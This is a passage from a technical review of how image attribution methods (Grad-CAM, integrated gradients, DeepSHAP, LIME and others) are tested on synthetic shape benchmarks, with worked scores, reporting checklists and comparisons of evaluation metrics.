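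The study also doesn't test faithfulness, because it compares the maps only with boxes around the objects. A map that highlights the dog's body can be faithful and still not help a user who doesn't know the breed, and it can even do harm. On the altered dog photographs, users who saw an explanation tended to accept the network's wrong label more often, and the maps often marked a broad part of the body without any distinguishing detail.

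The user study is from 2021, and its network and attribution methods are older. But even in 2026, Kuturin and colleagues ran no study with moderators, although they want to give moderators evidence for rejecting faked photographs. A shape task could provide a more direct test. The evaluator could train one network on the intended shape and another on a distractor, then check whether people can use the maps to tell the networks apart.

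### What to report

A reader can judge a result, or repeat it, only with the following information:

- **The network.** Its accuracy on each kind of image, the evidence that it uses the pixels in the mask, and how many networks the evaluator trained. Kuturin and colleagues found that no method beat the random map on one detector, which called nearly every edited photograph real, while most methods did on another.
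- **The mask.** Which objects it covers, any margin around them, and the area fraction for each size of shape.
- **The method.** The output it explains, the layer, the baseline and all other settings, with the images used to choose them.
- **The preparation.** Every step in order, including how the evaluator merged the channels and treated negative values, and the size of any blur.
- **The score.** The formula, the tie rule, and the tolerance or threshold.
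- **The controls.** Their scores after the same preparation, and the difference between the method and the best control on the same images, with an interval.
- **The images.** How many the evaluator scored, and how many maps were empty. In the study by Kuturin and colleagues, RISE, which averages random masks, has a hit rate of 0.80, the highest of all. It rests on five photographs, because the other 195 maps had no positive values.

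A made-up result for the rule "large box present" might be reported like this: "We measured concentration on the 10 by 10 box (f = 0.024) for five networks, using 6,000 images with all three objects. Integrated gradients with a black baseline, positive values only and no blur scored 0.81. Random values on the white pixels scored 0.68, an edge detector scored 0.46, and integrated gradients on untrained networks scored 0.66." The controls show that most of the 0.81 comes from the black background. Without them, a reader would know only that the score is 33 times the chance level.

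## What the tests have found about attribution methods

Few published results come with everything on that list, so each one has to be read together with its network, mask and score. The TextBox results of Kim and colleagues date from 2022, and the networks they used are now outdated. They tested fifteen attribution methods, counting variants, on small convolutional networks trained on the seven label rules, and repeated the tests on the well-known networks AlexNet and VGG16.

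### One relevant object, then several

When a single object determined the label, most methods passed on average, putting more than half of their attribution on that object and less on the distractors. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation failed.

The black background explains much of this split. Apart from Grad-CAM, nearly all the methods that passed multiply by the pixel's value in some form, unlike the four that failed, so they assign zero to black pixels. With a letter of 30 pixels, as in earlier examples, a map that has the same value on every white pixel and zero elsewhere also passes. Its average concentration is 0.80 under the rule "large box present", over the six buckets that contain the box, and 0.52 under the rule "A or B". The map contains no information about the network, so a pass on average is weak evidence.

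A stricter test counts only the buckets that contain both a relevant object and a distractor. Only the basic form of DeepLIFT passed in all of these buckets under both simple rules.

Concentration scores fell for every method when several objects were relevant. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached the pass mark of 0.5 on average, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. No method reached 0.5 on IoU. The only method to pass in every bucket of any complex rule was a variant of LRP, under the rule "both boxes present".

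The averages look better than the methods deserve because some buckets are easy. Under Complex-CR2, the small box determines the label if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise. Suppose a map always puts 80% of its attribution on the letter, if there is one, and the rest on whatever boxes are in the image:

| Objects in the image | Buckets | Relevant | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
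| letter | 2 | letter | 1.0 |
| letter, small box | 2 | letter | 0.8 |
| large box | 1 | large box | 1.0 |
| letter, large box | 2 | large box | 0.2 |
| both boxes | 1 | both boxes | 1.0 |
| letter, both boxes | 2 | both boxes | 0.2 |

The average over the ten buckets is 0.64, which is clearly a passing score, even though the map does not depend on the rule. Four of the buckets contain no distractor, so any map that highlights none of the black background gets a perfect score on them.

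The real maps behaved much like this one. Under Complex-CR2, most methods passed in a bucket where the small box was the only box, and all of them failed in buckets with the large box or with both. Thirteen of the fifteen had their lowest score on images with the large box and the letter B, mostly because they gave the letter more attribution than the box. Errors by the network can't explain this, since it labelled every test image in that bucket correctly. (In a few other buckets of the conditional rules, accuracy was as low as 90%.)

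Some attribution on the letter may be legitimate, though. An image with the large box and a B has label 0, but without the box it would have label 1. Write u for the network's output, between 0 and 1, on an image with neither object. The rule doesn't define a label for that image, so u could be anything. The Shapley values for label 1 are then

large box: −(1 + u)/2

letter: (1 − u)/2

The absolute values add up to 1, so the letter's share is (1 − u)/2. An exact Shapley map could put at most half of its attribution on an object that the mask counts as a distractor. Most of the tested methods put more than half there.

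The practical result was poor for someone who wants to find out what a network does. Kim and colleagues show maps from integrated gradients, one of the best methods in their tests, for the same four images under all seven rules. Every map highlights nearly every object. In one image, the large box looks like the most important object even for the network that only distinguishes A from B.

Two further sets of runs tested whether the results were due to the small networks. The small networks for the complex rules had two more layers than those for the simple rules, and that alone could have lowered some scores. In the first set, which used AlexNet and VGG16, both the average IoU and the IoU in the worst bucket again fell from simple to complex rules. The second set used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an algorithm has slightly altered to make it fail. Earlier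 work had suggested that the gradients of such networks highlight irrelevant objects less. This held for the gradient and SmoothGrad under the simple rules, but the scores of all methods still dropped under the complex rules.

### Right pixels, wrong signs

With a trained network, it is never certain that the mask marks the pixels the network uses. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by setting a network by hand to count the pixels of each colour. A method passes their test if its F1 score, which combines soft precision and soft recall, is at least 0.5. Their results show how much a method's score depends on its settings.

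DeepSHAP passed when the scoring ignored the signs of its attributions, but failed when positive and negative attributions were scored separately. It found the coloured pixels but gave some a positive value and others a negative one, even when they were neighbours with similar colours. The same mixture appeared on a photograph classified by a trained VGG16, although the correct signs there are unknown. A DeepSHAP map can therefore show a user which pixels matter, but a negative value isn't reliable evidence that a pixel counts against the class.

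LIME's result depended on the program used to segment the image. It failed with the Felzenszwalb algorithm. It passed with Quickshift at a threshold of 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6, and it passed at both thresholds with SAM, a large neural network trained to outline objects. The margins were small because only about half of the pixels in a patch have the patch's colour, and the rest have the background colour. If a segment fits the patch exactly, LIME gives the same value to both kinds of pixel, so precision is 0.5, recall is at most 1 and F1 is at most 0.67. If the segment is twice as large as the patch, precision falls to 0.25 and F1 to 0.4.

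Integrated gradients and occlusion both failed with the usual black baseline, (0, 0, 0), and passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20). Most people would hardly see the difference between the two colours. Integrated gradients gives every background pixel zero when the baseline is the true background colour. With a black baseline, the map also includes any response of the network to the shades between black and the background colour.

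It's debatable whether the method is wrong in that case. Integrated gradients with a black baseline explains why the output differs from the output on a black image. If turning black into dark grey changes the output, the background belongs in that explanation. The mask instead marks the pixels that matter compared with an image of plain background. This problem doesn't show up in TextBox because its background is black, the same as the usual baseline.

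Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation and IBA, which restricts the information passing through a middle layer of the network, can only show evidence in favour of a class. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored them only on positive evidence, and smoothed the mask used for scoring because the methods produce blurry maps. All three passed, and IBA did best. Their maps covered most of the relevant pixels, but enlarging the coarse map lowered Grad-CAM's precision, and the region chosen by extremal perturbation included pixels that didn't support the class.

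Scores that work by changing pixels were less reliable on the same network. The deletion and insertion tests agreed less with the true mask once the network reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. A third test, Sensitivity-N, removes random sets of N pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the total attribution of those pixels. Its rank correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.81 to 0.65. This was still the best result of the three, but a user with a real network cannot know how strongly it reacts to unfamiliar inputs.

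### Maps that mark only the edges

Tjoa and Guan tested eight methods on synthetic cell images, using ResNet34, AlexNet and VGG networks with average accuracies of 95% to 99%. A pixel counted as a hit only if the map put it in the right category: distinguishing feature, rest of the cell, or background. The most common error was failing to highlight relevant pixels, so recall was low in almost every case. Many methods highlighted only the edges of the cell's border, and most left the inside of the cell blank.

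The plain gradient on AlexNet had the highest average recall because its maps surrounded the cell with a halo of high values. Deconvolution also had fairly high recall, but its precision was low because it scattered artefacts over the image. AlexNet gave denser maps than the other two networks, and average recall on ResNet34 was very low.

These scores can't show whether a map is bad or the mask covers more than the network uses. A network may well recognise a round cell by its edge alone, and then a map of the edge is faithful, however much of the cell it omits. High recall also doesn't make up for the gradient's failure on TextBox. A halo raises recall because it covers the cell, but it also spills into the background, which would lower concentration.

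### Mask-free scores checked against a mask

Evaluators have to use scores that need no mask when photographs have no known answer. Domeniconi and colleagues (2026) used their shapes on picture-book scenes to find out which of these scores are reliable. They ran ten methods on four networks. ResNet18 and VGG11 are older convolutional networks, Swin-Tiny is a newer vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is a newer convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers.

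They measured the true quality of a map with cosine similarity,

sim = Σ aᵢmᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σmᵢ²)

where mᵢ is 1 on the shape and 0 elsewhere. Because it squares the values, this score forgives a faint background. If a 10 by 10 box in a 64 by 64 image has the value 1 and everything else has 0.025, concentration is 0.50 but cosine similarity is 0.99. It does require coverage, since a single bright pixel in the box scores only 0.1.

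Of the mask-free scores, the widely used Average Drop had the lowest correlation with cosine similarity. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence drops, and a smaller drop counts as better. A map of all ones gets a perfect score because it leaves the image unchanged.

An older composite score, ADCC, tries to prevent this by combining Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map computed on the masked image. ADCC is a harmonic mean:

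ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

A map of all ones has a complexity of 1, so its ADCC is zero. But Domeniconi and colleagues found that a map with 0.5 almost everywhere still scores high, because it only darkens the image, which the network can usually still classify correctly. With a coherency of 1 and an Average Drop of 0.1, such a map would have an ADCC of 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73.

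Their replacement, ARCC, uses ROAD in place of the last term. ROAD removes between 20% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked, and fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. The score is the average difference in the network's confidence between the two orders. A map without a useful ranking gets a ROAD score near zero. With a ROAD score of 0.02, the half-grey map would have an ARCC of 3/(1 + 2 + 50), or about 0.06.

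ARCC had the highest correlation with cosine similarity on the shapes. Domeniconi and colleagues also ran the comparison on FunnyBirds, the dataset of birds with removable parts, using that benchmark's own score as the standard. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well there, and Average Drop again came last.

ARCC's lead on the shapes may come partly from the design of the test. ARCC rewards maps with a low average value, and cosine similarity also favours mostly dark maps because many of the shapes are small. ROAD depends only on the ranking of the pixels. Raising every value of one map to the power 1/8, which makes dim areas much brighter, left its ROAD at 0.71 but lowered its ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. ROAD's good result on both datasets is the safer finding because ROAD does not directly reward mostly dark maps.

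### Six methods on bird silhouettes

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods across images, time series and tables of numbers. They tested six of these methods with a ResNet50 on black and white silhouettes of the FunnyBirds. The ground truth was the change in the network's output when a part of the bird was removed.

The tests used three scores. The similarity score scales both the map and the ground truth to a total of 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so identical maps score 1. The area under the curve (AUC) measures whether relevant pixels have higher values than randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 as chance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the map's distribution differs from the ground truth's, so lower is better.

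| Method | Similarity | AUC | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME ranks last by similarity and first by the other two scores. It works on segments, and a segmentation program easily separates a white bird from a black background, which is enough for a high AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that LIME and KernelSHAP still fail to assign the right importance to the right parts of the bird. A copy of the silhouette, made without using a network, would be a useful control.

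The gradient methods' small lead in similarity is doubtful. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.38 can't have a standard deviation above 0.49, and they reach it only if every image scores exactly 0 or 1. The standard deviation for integrated gradients is 0.43, so most images must score close to 0 or 1. But the gradient's AUC stays close to 0.5 on almost every image, which doesn't fit with near-perfect maps on a third of them. Perhaps some images have an empty or flat ground truth that a map can match trivially. The standard deviation printed for KernelSHAP's similarity, 1.210, is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. It is probably a copying error, since it equals the figure in the divergence column.

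On the tables of numbers, the gradient had a similarity of 0.98, far ahead of integrated gradients at 0.64 and LIME at 0.56. The definition of the ground truth explains this result. Each input's range from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 steps, and its true importance is the change in output when it goes down by one step, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. Integrated gradients scores lower because it measures something else, the contribution of each input to the difference in output from an input of all zeros. On the silhouettes, the ground truth comes from removing whole parts, and the gradient's advantage disappears.

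### Why studies disagree about Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

Results in this field often conflict. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods on a network that answers questions about rendered scenes, and reported that some of their findings contradict earlier comparisons. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are useful for tracing these conflicts because several benchmarks include both.

| Test | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
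|---|---|---|
| TextBox, one relevant object | passes on average | passes on average |
| TextBox, several relevant objects | drops sharply | just reaches the pass mark for concentration |
| counting colours | passes on positive evidence, with a smoothed mask | fails with a black baseline, passes with the background colour |
| grids of photographs, no blur | good at the last layer | close to chance |
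| grids of photographs, very wide blur, VGG11 | behind integrated gradients | ahead of Grad-CAM |

Object size explains part of Grad-CAM's drop on TextBox. The small network used for complex rules has a coarser grid, with cells of 16 by 16 pixels, which limits concentration as well as IoU. A map that highlights only the correct cell gets a concentration score of at most 0.39 for the 10 by 10 box, which is below the pass mark. In the colour-counting task, the smoothed mask removes most of this penalty.

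The results for integrated gradients depend most on the image background. A black baseline suits TextBox but not the colour-counting task, which has a dark grey background, and a photograph has no single background colour to use as the baseline. On the grids of photographs, the results also depend on whether the attributions are first blurred, which cancels neighbouring positive and negative values.

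Studies also differ in which layer they use. Domeniconi and colleagues applied Grad-CAM++ and its relatives at the end of each network's first stage, where the maps are sharper but noisier. Most other studies use the last convolutional layer, so maps labelled "Grad-CAM" can be quite different from one study to another.

Researchers disagree about whether Grad-CAM passes the random-weights test. Kim and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues for the finding that the gradient and Grad-CAM were among the few methods to pass. Tjoa and Guan cite the same paper for the opposite claim, that Grad-CAM's maps stay similar after the weights have been randomised. If Kim and colleagues' account is right, passing this test isn't enough, because the gradient passes it but failed on TextBox even with one relevant object.

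### From shapes to photographs

In the most direct test of transfer, Kim and colleagues kept the letters and boxes but put photographs of baseball stadiums behind them. Every method's concentration in its worst bucket fell far below the pass mark. Concentration was still lower for complex rules than for simple ones. Random-noise backgrounds also lowered the scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that results on TextBox are roughly an upper limit on how well a method can do in realistic conditions.

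Zhou and colleagues labelled bird photographs at random and inserted a feature, such as a watermark, that a network had to use to be accurate. Nearly all attribution should therefore have fallen on the area the feature can occupy. None of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution on an area that covered 40% of the image, or about three times as much per pixel as elsewhere.

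The methods identified a watermark more easily than the absence of one, although the network could base its prediction on either. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know why a scan got a negative result. A method like LIME can hide a watermark, but it can't easily add a missing one.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked attributions as the networks trained. A network must rely more on the inserted feature as its accuracy rises, so the feature's share of the attribution should rise too. Only SHAP with watermarks clearly showed this increase. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, while the other combinations of method and feature showed no consistent trend with visibility. No method reliably found faint artefacts, which are the ones a person is most likely to miss.

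Another kind of test uses trojaned networks, which are trained to give a chosen label whenever a small patch, the trigger, appears in a photograph. The patch serves as the mask. A 2023 benchmark scored sixteen methods by the average absolute difference between the map and the mask. Most beat an edge detector most of the time. Only one, which Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013, consistently beat a map of all zeros.

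Losing to a blank map sounds damning, but it corresponds to a standard that has already come up. Suppose a map's values lie between 0 and 1. Its total difference from the mask is

|M| − (attribution inside) + (attribution outside)

and for the blank map it is |M|. A map therefore wins exactly if more than half of its attribution lies on the patch, which is the pass mark of 0.5 for concentration. For a small patch, a background too faint to see is enough to fail. A map with one bright pixel on the patch would win, and so would a map that marks half of the patch and nothing else. The result shows that most methods spread their attribution widely, but a person might still have spotted the trigger in many of these maps.

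Another route to photographs is to validate a mask-free score on shapes and then use it where no mask exists. Domeniconi and colleagues computed ARCC for their ten methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
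| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| input times gradient | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

DeepLIFT ranks first on VGG11 but last on Swin-Tiny. Integrated gradients and input times gradient also score much lower on the two newer designs. Rankings from the older networks, which most of the shape benchmarks used, may therefore not hold for newer ones. Domeniconi and colleagues propose RefineCAM, which multiplies the map from an early layer by the maps from all later layers, so only pixels marked in every layer stay bright. It raised the score in 13 of 20 combinations of method and network, but lowered four of the five scores on Swin-Tiny. All these results are valid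 only if ARCC measures the same thing on photographs as it does on shapes, which can't be checked using the photographs themselves.

Zhang and colleagues defend simple tests by arguing that a method that fails in a controlled setting can't be relied on outside it. A shape task uses clean images and has a known answer, which leaves few explanations for a failure other than the method itself. The stadium results fit this view.

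But plain images aren't easier for every method. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM do worse on a box of 10 pixels than on a dog that fills half of a photograph. Integrated gradients uses dimmed versions of the image, which contain greys. Photographs contain these shades too, but a training set of only black and white pixels doesn't. Occlusion with a black patch suits TextBox better than photographs, because covering an object in TextBox produces an ordinary image from another bucket, while covering part of a photograph leaves a hole not found in ordinary photographs. DeepLIFT may also do better on simple images. Tjoa and Guan note that it filtered out much of the background on their cell images, although earlier work on photographs found that it returned large parts of the input image.

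A failure on shapes is most informative when its cause also exists in photographs. Such causes include confusion over which of several objects matters and DeepSHAP's mixed signs. A failure caused by a 16-pixel grid cell on a 10-pixel box is little evidence of how a method handles large objects. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run that avoids much of this guesswork. Before developers interpret the network they care about, they should train another that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it.
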